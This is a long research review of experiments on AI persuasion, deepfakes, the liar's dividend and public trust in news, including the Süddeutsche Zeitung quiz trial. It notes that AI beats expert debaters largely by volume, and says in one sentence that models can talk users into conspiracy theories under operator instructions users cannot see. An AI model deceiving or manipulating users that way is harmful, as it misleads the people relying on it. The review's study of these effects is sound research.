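
*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders in four experiments, with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. The research team came from Oxford, the UK AI Security Institute, Stanford and the London School of Economics. Participants did not know whether they were chatting with a person or a model. All the debaters had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

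| Human persuaders | Points they moved opinions | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people (132) | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament (87) | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers (19) | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters (56) | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching (43) | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters' coaching consisted of eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Afterwards they made about 50% more factual claims, but the gain in persuasiveness was too small to distinguish from chance.

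The coached debaters caught up only when the researchers held the AI to roughly human length and speed. Debaters had been writing about 54 words per reply in 95 seconds, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. With the restriction, the AI's lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero, and it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. The experiment can't separate the effects of length and speed because the restriction changed both together. But it suggests that the AI won by volume and had no special insight into how people think, which is what McKenna's argument depends on.

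The last experiment measured real donations to Save the Children. Eighteen canvassers came from a fundraising firm that had collected for the charity for seven years. After the conversation, each participant could donate any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a chat about something else, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

Participants were also poor at judging whether they were being told the truth. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether participants felt that their partner had lied or made things up. Unlike the receivers in most lie-detection experiments, they had plenty of content to check, but it arrived too fast, and most of them probably knew little about the subjects.

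### Reasons to expect less in daily life

The researchers give several reasons for caution. They paid participants about £12 an hour, and a typical conversation in the political experiments lasted 14 minutes. Few people would spend that long arguing about housing policy with an unknown account. Campaigns have always found it harder to get attention than to write a good argument, and AI doesn't obviously change that. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) presents chatbots as a powerful alternative to campaign advertisements, but advertisements also reach people who haven't agreed to a conversation.

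Inattention can protect people from persuasion, but it also makes them less likely to notice fakes. Someone who glances at a picture for half a second is less likely to examine it for flaws than a study participant asked to find them. Laboratory studies therefore probably overstate both how well chatbots persuade people and how well people spot synthetic images in daily life.

The effects on opinion also fade. In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. When Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted their 2026 participants five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to an undetectable 0.4. The effect on donations had disappeared. A lasting shift of two points could still matter in a close election if a campaign could reach enough voters, and nobody yet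 knows whether the effects of repeated conversations accumulate. A scammer doesn't need a lasting effect, because a victim only has to believe the caller until they have sent the money.

A deeper objection is that much of this persuasion may not be deceptive. If a chatbot gives someone ten relevant and accurate facts about housing policy, and they change their mind, they have probably reasoned well. The 2025 experiments measured persuasion on issues where reasonable people disagree, so a shift in opinion isn't evidence that anyone was fooled. However, *Believe Me*, a commentary on the 2026 experiments, points out that an accurate article can still mislead by what it omits, leaving fact-checkers with nothing to correct.

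People might also discount arguments they know come from AI. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, reports that labelling an argument as AI-generated can make it less persuasive, but the 2026 paper cites research that found no such effect. The experts were also strangers to the participants, and a friend or family doctor might have done better against the AI.

### Using AI to correct false beliefs

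The same abilities can lead people away from falsehoods. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had people describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it, then discuss it with a chatbot that responded to that evidence. Belief in the theory fell by about a fifth on average, and the reduction lasted at least two months. Many psychologists had thought that evidence could rarely change such beliefs. Hinds and colleagues note that AI explanations can also help people identify misleading information online.

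Models can also talk people into conspiracy theories, so whether a chatbot corrects or deceives its users depends heavily on its operator's instructions, which users usually can't see.

Correcting false beliefs also requires some trust. The believers in the 2024 experiment couldn't check, during the conversation, most of what the chatbot told them, and they changed their minds because they accepted much of it. The chatbot could not have helped people who had learned to dismiss everything from an AI.

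## Experiments on whether people stop believing what is real

Someone who dismisses everything from an AI shows generalised distrust, the fourth link in the worry about deceptive content that is easy to produce. Researchers have looked for this distrust in two kinds of experiment. In one, they show people fakes, or warn people about them, and then measure how readily those people believe what they see. In the other, a politician calls a genuine report or video fake, and the researchers measure whether this works.

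An experiment needs both real and fake items to distinguish generalised distrust from better judgement. Suppose people accept 70% of real videos and 60% of fake ones, and a warning cuts their acceptance of fakes to 50%. If they still accept 70% of the real videos, their ability to tell real from fake (d′) has roughly doubled, from 0.27 to 0.52. If they now accept only 60% of the real videos, d′ barely changes, at 0.25, and they have just become readier to say "fake". Several of the experiments report results for only real or only fake items, so their results can't distinguish these outcomes.

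### Exposure, warnings and lessons

*Deepfakes and Disinformation* (Vaccari and Chadwick, 2020) reports one of the earliest experiments, on 2,005 people in Britain. The researchers used a BuzzFeed video in which Barack Obama seems to insult Donald Trump, until a split screen reveals the comedian Jordan Peele doing the voice. Two groups saw clips that stopped before the reveal, and a third saw the whole video. The researchers then asked whether Obama had ever called Trump a "dipshit". The clips fooled no more people than the full video did. In the clip groups, 15% and 16% said yes, compared with 17% in the full-video group. But 35% and 37% of the clip groups said they didn't know, compared with 28% of the full-video group.

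People who answered "don't know" then reported less trust in news on social media, even after the researchers adjusted for participants' earlier trust. Vaccari and Chadwick concluded that deepfakes may reduce trust by making people uncertain. The evidence is thin. The loss of trust they traced to uncertainty averaged about 0.015 points on a four-point scale, and overall trust hardly differed between the groups. Unsure participants may also have differed from the others in ways nobody measured. Everyone saw some version of the same fake, so the experiment can't show whether sensitivity or response bias changed. Chadwick advised readers to ignore the *Washington Post*'s headline on the study because it somewhat misrepresented the findings.

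*The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes* (Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow, 2022) compared a real video with a deepfake of the same speech. The real video, filmed for the study in 2020, showed an actor posing as a politician who wanted doctors to try essential oils on cancer patients before conventional medicine. Each of 1,396 participants saw one version, and about half saw a warning above it that computers could now make people appear to say things they had never said.

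Without the warning, participants could not tell the deepfake from the real video. On a seven-point scale, the warning raised participants' belief that they were watching a deepfake by 0.5 points among those who saw the deepfake and by 0.73 points among those who saw the real video. The difference between these increases could easily be due to chance. The warning therefore made participants more inclined to believe that either video was fake (response bias), but no better at telling the two apart (sensitivity).

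The team then showed 1,925 people a genuine clip from 2002 in which Mitt Romney promised to protect a woman's right to choose an abortion. All of them knew that Romney was a Republican, so the clip was real but surprising. The table shows how many people thought each clip was a deepfake. (The answers for the real video of the actor are not included.)

| Clip | Warning shown | Not a deepfake | Undecided | Deepfake |
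|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfake of the actor | No | 44% | 32% | 24% |
| Deepfake of the actor | Yes | 26% | 39% | 35% |
| Genuine clip of Romney | No | 30% | 46% | 24% |
| Genuine clip of Romney | Yes | 25% | 41% | 35% |

The warning made people about as likely to call the genuine Romney clip fake as to call the actor's deepfake fake. The genuine clip showed Romney supporting access to abortion, but the share of its viewers who said he had ever done so was 14 percentage points lower among those who saw the warning. Because asking whether a video is fake itself raises suspicion, the researchers left that question until the end.

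However, a warning directly above a clip is an unusually strong trigger for disbelief, because viewers could reasonably have taken it as a comment on that clip. Ternovski and colleagues caution that other ways of informing people might not have this effect.

In *Echoes of Doubt*, Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues (2025) separated the warning from the items people had to judge. In November 2023 they assigned 897 Canadian adults to three groups. One group watched a two-minute lesson in which ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney produced a fake news story that Vladimir Putin had been convicted of war crimes. Another watched the same tools create a poem and a picture of a car made of potatoes. The third watched nothing. Everyone then saw eight news items, four genuine and four false and made with AI, and said whether each event had happened.

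The lesson on disinformation raised the odds of a "fake" answer by 16%, roughly the same as going from 50% of answers to 54%. The effect was about the same for genuine and false news, and people did not get better at telling the two apart. Average sensitivity (d′, where 0 is guessing) was 0.12 in the group that watched nothing and 0.14 in the group that watched the disinformation lesson, so both groups were close to guessing. Most people who watched that lesson said that it scared them and that they no longer knew what to believe.

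This is better evidence that such a lesson doesn't help than that it does harm. The analysis that found the 16% increase treated some 7,000 answers as independent, although each person gave eight, which makes the result look more certain than it is. When Tulin and colleagues calculated a response bias for each person, the average lean towards "fake" was 0.22 after the disinformation lesson and 0.07 with no lesson, but the differences among the three groups were not statistically significant. People who said they were unfamiliar with generative AI also gave more "fake" answers than people who knew about it. If learning about AI were the main cause of doubt, the opposite would be more likely.

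The lesson also gave no tips for recognising fakes, and the researchers had avoided items that nearly everyone would judge the same way. A lesson with useful tips might help people tell real items from fake ones. Ternovski and colleagues cite training that made people somewhat better at spotting deepfakes, though the benefit varied with viewers' political knowledge and digital skills.

Similar problems had appeared in earlier research on ordinary misinformation. Tulin and colleagues review studies in which warnings and media-literacy lessons lowered belief in true news as well as false. In some of these studies, belief in false news fell more than belief in true news, so people became better at telling the two apart but believed fewer true stories. Whether that is an improvement overall depends on how much of the news people see is false.

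### Learning that something was fake

Weikmann, Greber and Nikolaou (2025), in *After Deception*, tested how discovering that a recording had fooled them affects people's trust in media, in an experiment with 951 people in Germany. Participants encountered either a real item or a deepfake, as audio, ordinary video or 360° video, which lets viewers look in any direction. After the researchers revealed that an item was fake, participants rated media as less credible in all three formats. Ratings did not fall among people who had encountered a real item.

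The procedure also affected people's confidence in telling real from fake, even when what they had seen was real. People rated media in general and their own abilities, so the ratings can't show whether anyone became better or worse at judging actual recordings. The researchers also made sure that everyone who saw a deepfake found out, which often doesn't happen outside the laboratory.

Fakes may make people doubt real content even when nobody is deceived. In *Seeing Is Not Believing*, an MIT Media Lab study with 100 participants, Wolf, Samaradivakara and colleagues (2026) showed one group AI-generated videos that were clearly labelled as such, and the other group videos made by people. Both groups then watched only human-made videos. Those who had started with AI videos expressed more doubt about the authenticity of the later ones, and felt less confident in their judgements and less socially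 connected.

This is a direct sign of doubt spreading to real material, but the doubt may be rational. Someone who has just watched a series of AI videos has good reason to expect more. Street's account of lie detection predicts the same response. The study can't show how long the doubt lasts once the situation changes.

In *The Modality-Congruent Carryover Effect*, Choi (2026) showed participants fake celebrity news as text or video in a two-wave online experiment. Those who found it hard to tell whether the news was authentic became less confident in their ability to do so, which made them less inclined to believe or engage with unrelated fake news later. Choi reports this effect for later items in the same format as the first, so trouble judging a video might make people wary of videos but not of written news.

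Wolf and colleagues' participants doubted real videos, and Choi's doubted fake news. Neither result shows that people became worse or better at telling real from fake, because Wolf and colleagues' later videos were all real and Choi's finding concerns only fake items. Someone who had merely become readier to say "fake" would doubt both kinds.

*How do people watch AI-generated videos of physical scenes?* (Shi, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) offers a clue to how this readiness develops. The researchers tracked the eye movements of 40 people who watched a mixture of real and AI-generated videos. Where people looked depended more on whether they thought a video was real than on whether it was. Shi and colleagues suggest that merely knowing a video might be AI-generated can lead people to search for anomalies instead of watching passively. Real footage also contains odd shadows and awkward movements,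 so someone looking for flaws may well find them there.

### When politicians call real scandals fake

Politicians can benefit from this kind of doubt, an advantage known as the liar's dividend. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, measured it in five experiments with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Participants read a report or watched a video of one of four real scandals in which politicians, two Democrats and two Republicans, had made embarrassing or insensitive remarks. None of the four politicians was still in office or running for it.

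In four of the experiments, the politician then either gave no response or falsely claimed that the story was fake. One version of this claim appealed to general uncertainty about what is real, and the other blamed political opponents. The table shows how much each version raised support for the politician compared with silence. The effects are in standard deviations, so that results from different scales can be compared. Political psychologists usually consider 0.1 a small effect and 0.2 a medium one.

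| False claim | Written report (four experiments) | Video, February 2021 | Video, November 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appeals to uncertainty | +0.17 | No significant gain | No significant gain |
| Blames opponents | +0.21 | No significant gain | +0.14 |

For a single short statement, a false claim by the politician raised support substantially when the scandal was reported in writing. In the February 2021 experiment, 44% of people who read about a scandal and saw no response said they would not support the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who saw a false claim. The claims raised support among voters from both parties. Blaming opponents raised it by 0.28 among people who shared the politician's party and by 0.17 among supporters of the other party.

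Video protected much better against lying, since only one of the four tests with video produced a gain. Schiff and colleagues can't tell why that one differed. It was part of the November 2022 experiment, which took place just after the midterm elections, when party loyalties may have been stronger, and recruited people through a different survey company. The share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes had also fallen, from 22% in February 2021 to 8% in November 2022. If greater awareness was the cause, the dividend for video has probably grown since.

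The wording of the denials may explain part of the gap between text and video. The politician only had to say that a written report was false, but had to claim that a video was a deepfake, which is more specific and perhaps less plausible.

### How much of the dividend comes from fakery

People in trouble denied true stories long before AI, so some of the benefit of calling a story misinformation might come from the denial itself. In October 2021, Schiff and colleagues had 2,996 people read a written account of a scandal, followed by an apology, a plain denial or a claim that the story was misinformation. Support was 0.10 standard deviations higher after the claim of misinformation than after the apology. It was also 0.06 higher than after the plain denial, but a difference that small could easily be chance.

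It is unclear whether calling a story fake news helps liars more than a simple "I never said that." Schiff and colleagues suggest that even plain denials might work better today because people know that fakes exist. To test this, they would have needed a group of voters who had never heard of fake news.

The politicians gained support even when people's belief in the scandal didn't clearly fall. In early experiments, the researchers asked in general terms whether people believed the story, and found no significant change. In a November 2022 experiment with written reports, they asked whether the politician had "really said" the offensive words. Of those who saw no response, 44% thought so, compared with 35% or 36% of those who read a false claim. The clearer question may have detected an effect that the earlier ones missed. Some people might also admire a politician who fights back, whether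 or not they believe the denial.

False claims of misinformation did not reduce trust in the media compared with no response. Trust was 0.12 standard deviations lower after such a claim than after an apology, but it was also 0.09 standard deviations lower after a plain denial than after an apology. Most likely, an apology raises trust in journalists by confirming that they got the story right. These results count against the idea that every false claim of misinformation damages belief in everything else. However, only 23% to 33% of people in the groups that saw no response said they trusted the media, so trust had less room to fall than it might elsewhere.

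### A dividend for video in Germany

Grohmann, Halle and Appel, in *Deepfake! A Liar’s Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, doubted that video was still such good protection. They noted that half of Schiff and colleagues' videos were somewhat familiar to participants, and that familiar information tends to seem truer. In early 2024 they showed 182 people in Germany genuine clips of two little-known US state politicians slurring their words. Participants had to imagine seeing the clip on social media with a claim that the politician was drunk, then read a made-up statement in which the politician either called the video a deepfake or apologised.

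Participants rated each politician's leadership ability from 1 to 7, and also rated how far the video seemed technically manipulated, with 4 meaning "undecided".

| | Leadership after a deepfake claim | Leadership after an apology | Manipulation after a deepfake claim | Manipulation after an apology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politician A | 4.39 | 2.97 | 5.21 | 4.09 |
| Politician B | 4.07 | 3.01 | 4.12 | 3.32 |

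Claiming that the video was fake led to leadership ratings 1.22 points higher on average than apologising did, a difference of about one standard deviation. That is around ten times the advantage Schiff and colleagues found for written reports, though the two teams measured different things.

Comparing a deepfake claim with an apology may overstate the dividend. A politician who apologises for being drunk at work has confirmed the accusation, so leadership ratings should fall. Ratings after a deepfake claim were close to 4, the middle of the scale, where someone with no strong opinion of an unfamiliar politician might place them anyway. The difference may therefore be mostly due to the apology lowering ratings, and staying silent might have worked as well as lying. Grohmann and colleagues chose the apology because it used to be the usual response to video evidence, and they recommend that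 future experiments include silence.

Grohmann and colleagues also estimate that only 0.20 of the 1.22 points, about a sixth of the effect, came from participants becoming more convinced of the false claim that the video was manipulated. The true share may be higher, because they measured this belief with a single question, and rough measures tend to make such estimates too low. It could also be lower, since people who already thought well of the politician may have been more inclined to call the video fake.

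The formula that Darapaneni and colleagues use treats the liar's dividend entirely as a loss of credibility for the recording. If Grohmann and colleagues' estimate is roughly right, the formula would leave out most of what a politician gains by lying instead of apologising. Provenance credentials could show that a video is genuine, but they would not remove whatever part of the penalty comes from confessing.

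Participants were also quite uncertain about genuine footage. Even after Politician A had apologised, they rated the video 4.09 on average for manipulation, slightly on the fake side of "undecided". Slurred speech may invite suspicion because slowing down a recording can produce a similar effect. The experiment showed that the politician's claim pushed participants towards "fake", but it included no fake videos, so it can't show whether they could have told real from fake.

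The deepfake claim had no significant effect on trust in the media, as in the American experiments. People who thought the video was manipulated trusted the media a little less (a correlation of −0.20), but this could mean that distrustful people are quicker to suspect manipulation. Nearly two-thirds of the participants were students, and none had a stake in the politicians' careers. Voters who knew a politician might be harder to fool, or more eager to believe an excuse.

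### False claims and real deepfakes in Sudan

Evidence from outside the laboratory shows that whether people believe a recording is fake depends heavily on who says so. Mohamed (2025), in *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes*, analysed replies to posts on X during Sudan's civil war. In July 2023 the politician Mubarak Ardol said that a leaked recording of him talking with two other men was AI-generated. Later investigations found that it was authentic. Mohamed classified 105 of the most-liked replies. The writer distrusted Ardol's claim in 91.4% of them and accepted it in only 1.9%.

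The most common reason was that AI couldn't have made such a recording. People pointed to overlapping voices, local expressions and private jokes. That was a sensible argument in 2023, but it gets weaker as voice cloning improves. Others cited Ardol's reputation or told him to take responsibility for what he had said. A few replied that he wasn't important enough for anyone to bother faking.

Mohamed also examined reactions to an actual deepfake. In March 2024, a foreign news presenter posted a recording that seemed to show Sudan's army chief, Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, ordering an attack on civilians. The Sudanese fact-checking group Beam Reports found that AI had generated it. Of 106 popular replies, 82.1% expressed distrust and 9.4% trust.

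Few people gave the quality of the recording as their reason for distrust, so this is weaker evidence of good judgement than it appears. Of the reasons Mohamed identified in the distrustful replies, 37% concerned the presenter's reputation or motives, 19% concerned factual errors in the post, and 15% were expressions of support for al-Burhan or his side. Only 10% mentioned AI or fakery. Some people accepted the recording as real but defended what al-Burhan seemed to say in it.

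People who simply distrusted whoever had posted would have reached the right verdict both times, but they would have been wrong if the presenter had posted a genuine recording. Such distrust is partly the vigilance about sources that Sperber and Mercier describe, and it can be reasonable when a source has a poor record. But people who distrust sources based on which side those sources are on will reject unwelcome content just as readily when it is true as when it is fake.

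The clearest example is a rumour early in the war that Hemedti, the leader of the paramilitary force fighting the army, was dead. Supporters of the army dismissed new footage of him as AI-generated, although detection software did not support this claim. Beam Reports later surveyed 378 people who had heard the rumour and then seen a video of him. Of these, 52.6% believed the video was real, and the rest doubted it or weren't sure. Ardol had failed to convince people that a recording of him was fake, but many people wanted Hemedti dead and so had a reason to accept the same claim about him.

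Social media replies are a rough guide to public opinion. People who reply are often more political than those who only read, and ranking replies by likes favours whichever opinion is already popular. Mohamed also counted a reply as distrustful if its writer rejected either the recording or the message accompanying it. The percentages therefore describe attitudes in the replies to two posts and can't show how accurately Sudanese people judge recordings.

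### From one session to lasting habits

Most of these experiments measured people's reactions within minutes. Default trust is a habit, and one session is weak evidence of whether it has changed. The doubt might fade quickly. PsyPost describes an experiment in which deepfakes damaged politicians' reputations, but viewers' negative feelings had largely disappeared within a week. Media-literacy warnings had almost no measurable effect in that experiment.

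Repeated warnings might have a more lasting effect. When Ternovski and colleagues searched five popular US news sites in March 2021, they found about 11,700 articles that mentioned deepfakes, and 62.5% of them contained words such as "threat" or "danger". The searches picked up some irrelevant articles, but regular readers had clearly come across the subject more than once. But Grohmann and colleagues raise the possibility that people will eventually stop believing politicians who keep calling real videos fake.

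Researchers compare people who have just seen a warning with people who haven't, but both groups have been reading such coverage of deepfakes for years. If it has already made everyone more suspicious, comparing the groups won't reveal the change. Tulin and colleagues think that even their participants who watched no lesson had begun to lean towards disbelief, but that group's average lean was too small to distinguish from zero and would depend on which news items the researchers had chosen. To detect a gradual change, researchers would have to give similar people the same task year after year.

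Participants also had little reason to check anything. Only 1.7% of the people in Vaccari and Chadwick's experiment said they had looked for more information after watching the video. In daily life, someone who doubts a report can look it up on a site they trust, and if it turns out to be true, they have lost a few minutes. A field trial with a German newspaper was better suited to studying what readers do next. Courts can also scrutinize denials in ways that survey participants can't.

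The experiments also removed much of what people normally use to decide whom to believe. Schiff and colleagues, for example, cropped news banners out of their videos so that participants' opinions of a broadcaster would not affect the results. Nearly all of the material concerned politicians, celebrities or events in the news. None of the experiments tested whether people who have learned to doubt a clip of a senator also doubt their own grandson on the phone, and they may still believe him.

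## Field trials and surveys of trust outside the laboratory

In daily life, people decide how much to trust what they see based partly on how common they think fakes are. They could be badly wrong, because even researchers have no good estimate of the rate.

### How many fakes people meet, and how many they think they meet

Full Fact's *AI-Generated Misinformation in the UK* covers 112 pieces of misinformation that AI had created or altered, which the British fact-checking charity assessed with the University of Westminster. People in the UK saw them tens of millions of times between January 2025 and March 2026. The researchers judged 94 substantively misleading and the other 18 only narrowly inaccurate. They thought 46 could cause or contribute to a specific harm, such as vigilante violence, a loss to scammers or damage to someone's health, and that the other 66 had little or no potential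 to do so.

These shares describe a set of known falsehoods, so they don't show how much of what people see is AI misinformation. Full Fact's claim that more people in the UK see such material than ever before is very likely true, but a sample from a single period can't show a trend. Tens of millions of views is also less than it sounds, since fifty million over 15 months would be less than one per UK resident, and many people scroll past hundreds of posts a day. The true total must be higher, because the sample wasn't meant to be complete.

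Other counts have similar problems. ANO Dialog Regions (АНО "Диалог Регионы", 2026), a state-linked Russian organisation, identified 24 deepfakes in 2023, 84 in 2024 and 627 in 2025, including 288 in the last three months of 2025. A rise that steep probably reflects a real increase, but such counts also depend on how hard an organisation looks and what it chooses to call fake. Counts of all synthetic content are much larger. *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption* (Campante, Durante and colleagues, 2026) cites a Columbia Journalism Review campaign that put the number of AI-generated images at 34 million a day. Most of those are presumably illustrations, adverts and jokes that don't deceive anyone.

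Tulin and colleagues note that people encounter misinformation less often than is commonly assumed, but worry about it a good deal. They base the first point on figures from Acerbi and colleagues that predate today's AI tools.

АПН's *46% россиян перестали верить видеоконтенту в интернете* (2026), a Russian news report, describes a poll by the state-owned pollster VCIOM in which 55% of internet users were sure they had come across deepfakes and another 18% thought they might have. This doesn't conflict with a count of 627, since one deepfake can reach millions of people, but neither figure gives the base rate.

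People can be no better than chance at telling whether a particular picture is AI-generated. In *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) showed 2,870 British adults an article about protests in California from the news site The Conversation. Some saw the original agency photograph and others a closely matched AI version, with or without a line stating where the picture came from. Participants then had to say whether the image was AI-generated. Without that line, 47.2% of those who saw the real photograph said it was AI-generated, as did 45.8% of those who saw the AI image. Crediting the photographer lowered the share who mistook the real photograph for AI only to 42.9%.

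The type of image hardly affected newsletter sign-ups, which stayed between 36.5% and 39.3%. But people who thought the image was AI-generated were about 10 percentage points less likely to sign up, even when the photograph was real. Adena and colleagues conclude that beliefs drive behaviour. This conclusion is uncertain because participants judged the image only after deciding whether to sign up, and some who disliked the article may have been quicker to call its picture fake. Participants also had to answer yes or no, so those with no idea would have said "yes" about half the time.

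Still, the belief that fakes are common could plausibly do damage even if fakes are rare. In the decision model, a listener who expected 900 fakes and received 2 ignored every message. Similarly, if alarming coverage convinced most readers that news photographs were synthetic, genuine photographs would lose much of their value as evidence, even if newspapers had never printed a fake. A trial at a German newspaper came close to testing this, because it changed what readers thought about fakes without changing how many circulated.

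### The Süddeutsche Zeitung trial

Süddeutsche Zeitung, Germany's largest non-tabloid newspaper, had about 285,000 online subscribers in 2024 and is known for breaking the Panama Papers story. In February and March 2025, it invited subscribers by email, and 1% of its website's visitors by pop-up, to take a short picture quiz. The economists Filipe Campante, Ruben Durante and Ananya Sen ran the experiment with Felix Hagemeister, who works for the newspaper.

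About half of the 17,199 participants, chosen at random, saw three pairs of pictures, each with one real and one AI-generated image, and were asked which image was AI-generated. The other half saw similar pairs of real pictures and had to say which countries the pictures came from.

Each question in the AI quiz had four possible answers (left, right, both or neither), so random guessing would average 25%. Readers averaged 28%. More than a third got all three questions wrong, and about one in forty got all three right. Readers who took the geography quiz averaged 88%.

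Afterwards, readers rated how problematic they found the current ease of making realistic disinformation, on a scale from 0 to 6. Those who had taken the geography quiz averaged about 5.5, and the AI quiz raised concern by 0.22 points, or 0.3 standard deviations. Readers also rated their trust in six news outlets and platforms from 0 to 3, and trust in all six fell.

| Outlet or platform | Trust after the geography quiz (0–3) | Effect of the AI quiz | Effect as a share of trust |
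|---|---|---|---|
| Süddeutsche Zeitung | 2.91 | −0.019 | −0.7% |
| ARD and ZDF (public broadcasters) | 2.80 | −0.023 | −0.8% |
| Bild (tabloid) | 0.82 | −0.049 | −6% |
| Instagram | 0.76 | −0.047 | −6% |
| TikTok | 0.26 | −0.020 | −8% |
| X | 0.25 | −0.031 | −12% |

These are small changes. Campante, Durante and colleagues put the overall fall in trust at 0.1 standard deviations in an earlier working paper with the same title (2025), and at 0.05 in their July 2026 slides. Both figures seem roughly right, since the detailed results show a fall of about 0.09 on an index combining the six ratings and of 0.04 to 0.07 for each outlet or platform.

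The quiz lowered trust even in the newspaper that ran it. Readers lost less than 1% of their trust in the newspaper and the public broadcasters, compared with 6% to 12% of their trust in the tabloid and the social platforms, so the relative loss fell mainly on sources they already distrusted. In raw points, however, the newspaper lost about as much as TikTok, so whether the distrust looks selective or general depends on the measure.

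The team also tracked about 6,000 readers afterwards, with their consent, as Price notes in *AI increases misinformation and the value of trusted news* (2025). Over the next three days, those who had taken the AI quiz visited the newspaper's pages 2.5% more often than the others, or about 0.11 extra visits a day on an average of 4.7. After five days, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

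About three-quarters of the extra visits came from heavy readers, who already made about 11 visits a day, while light readers visited no more often than before. Campante (2025), in *AI Misinformation and Trust in News*, preregistered this comparison without predicting its direction. Readers did not click on more articles about AI or sport, and the extra visits did not come through social media. Most of them seem simply to have opened the newspaper more often.

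Subscriber retention was 1.1% higher after five months, meaning about a third fewer people had cancelled. That is a difference of fewer than 40 subscribers in Campante and colleagues' tracked sample. It is statistically significant, but a replication in a larger group would be useful, especially since the extra visits had faded within weeks. The team estimates that the effect would be worth €456,000 a year if it held for all the newspaper's online subscribers.

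The AI quiz raised concern by 0.31 points among readers who found it hard and by 0.08 among those who didn't, and visits and retention also rose more in the first group. But difficulty wasn't randomly assigned, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Failing a quiz might also change people's behaviour whatever the quiz is about. Readers who struggled with the geography quiz didn't change their behaviour, but this is only partly reassuring, since few readers found that quiz really hard.

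The effect on attitudes may not last or may not occur everywhere. In February 2026 the team surveyed a different sample of 1,683 people and found no effect on concern or trust. The survey was probably large enough to detect a rise in concern as big as the first one.

A larger trial took place in September and October 2025. Campante and colleagues (2025) planned to divide about 150,000 subscribers into three groups of roughly 50,000, according to their registration, *Information Interventions about Deepfakes and their Impact on News Consumption*. One group received an email linking to an article that used a quiz to teach readers how to spot deepfake videos, another received a link to a different article, and the third received no email.

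This design is better in some ways, because it gives readers practical advice as well as a reason to worry, and because comparing the two groups that received emails separates the effect of the lesson from the effect of hearing from the newspaper. But the team's July 2026 slides did not report how the lesson affected browsing or subscriptions. Even with 150,000 people, the trial could miss a small effect. If one in ten subscribers took the quiz and it lowered their cancellation rate by 1.2 percentage points, the rate for their whole group would fall by only 0.12 points. Two groups of 50,000 would often differ by that much by chance.

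### Why distrust can send people to a trusted source

Campante had the idea for the first trial while reading about deepfakes before the 2024 American election. In beSpacific's *Trusted news sites may benefit in an internet full of AI-generated fakes*, he says that if trustworthiness "becomes really scarce, then it becomes very valuable".

In the team's model, readers want accurate news, and every outlet's reports contain some error. Cheap fakes increase an ordinary outlet's error by Δ. A careful outlet can keep some fakes out, so its error increases by only αΔ, where α is between 0 and 1.

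Suppose a newspaper's error is 2 and a social media feed's is 3, on an invented scale, and that the feed's error rises by Δ = 4 and the newspaper's by αΔ. If α is 0.25, the newspaper's error rises to 3 and the feed's to 7. A reader should then trust the newspaper somewhat less than before, but has much more reason to choose it over the feed. If α were 0.9, the newspaper's error would rise to 5.6, and many readers might give up on both.

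The model offers a possible explanation for why readers trusted the newspaper less but visited it more, but the trial doesn't prove that explanation. The quiz came from the newspaper itself, which the team's slides introduce with the slogan "The truth cannot be generated. Only investigated." It may therefore have worked as an advertisement, by reminding subscribers that they were paying people to check pictures for them. An extension of the model predicts that trustworthy outlets will be able to charge more. The quiz had no effect on how much readers said they would pay, though their answers are a weaker test than whether they cancel.

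The more serious limit is that about 94% of the participants already subscribed to the newspaper, and their average trust in it was 2.91 out of 3. When they became worried, they could turn to a newspaper they trusted. Someone who trusts no outlet might respond to the same quiz by reading less news or by believing only friends. The result also provides little evidence about honest sources without a reputation. If readers move from an unknown blogger to a famous newspaper, the newspaper gains and an honest blogger loses as much as a dishonest one. Sperber and Mercier's view predicts this pattern.

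Many Europeans say they want help from institutions. heise online's *Europeans* describes a Vodafone Institute survey of 12,086 eligible voters, who looked to traditional media, AI detectors and state regulation to protect democracy from AI fakes. They thought people's own media literacy would be less effective.

### What surveys of trust have found

The Reuters Institute's annual *Digital News Report* offers the broadest comparison. The 2026 edition, summarised in Advanced Television's *Trust in news hits record low* (2026), covers almost 100,000 respondents in 48 markets. Overall trust in news was 37%, the lowest since the institute began measuring it in 2015. Trust fell in 29 markets, by five points or more in 19 of them, and by ten points in the Philippines. In the United States, 25% of people said they trusted most news most of the time, and only 15% of right-leaning Americans did.

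Trust in most individual news brands held up in most markets. The exceptions include CBS News and Fox News, which both lost ten points in a year, and CNN, which lost six. AI seems unlikely to be the main cause of those drops, since it would be odd for fakes to reduce trust in a few American broadcasters so much without affecting most other brands.

People may tell pollsters that they trust "the news" less, even if they trust each source as much as before, if they get more of their news from sources they trust less. The share of people who name social media and video networks as their main source of news rose from 22% to 30% in five years. Suppose people always trusted 60% of what they got from news organisations and 20% of what they got from social media. If social media's share of their news also rose from 22% to 30%, the share of all news they trusted would fall from 51% to 48%.

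German surveys are more directly about AI. heise online's *Studie* (October 2026) reports that AI videos are massively undermining trust in video, that most Germans fall for deepfakes, and that the public wants strict labelling rules. The first two findings seem to describe opposite problems, because falling for a deepfake means trusting too much. Both could be true if people distrust video in general but still believe the clip in front of them. Truth-default theory predicts something similar, because a general opinion about video need not trigger suspicion of a particular clip.

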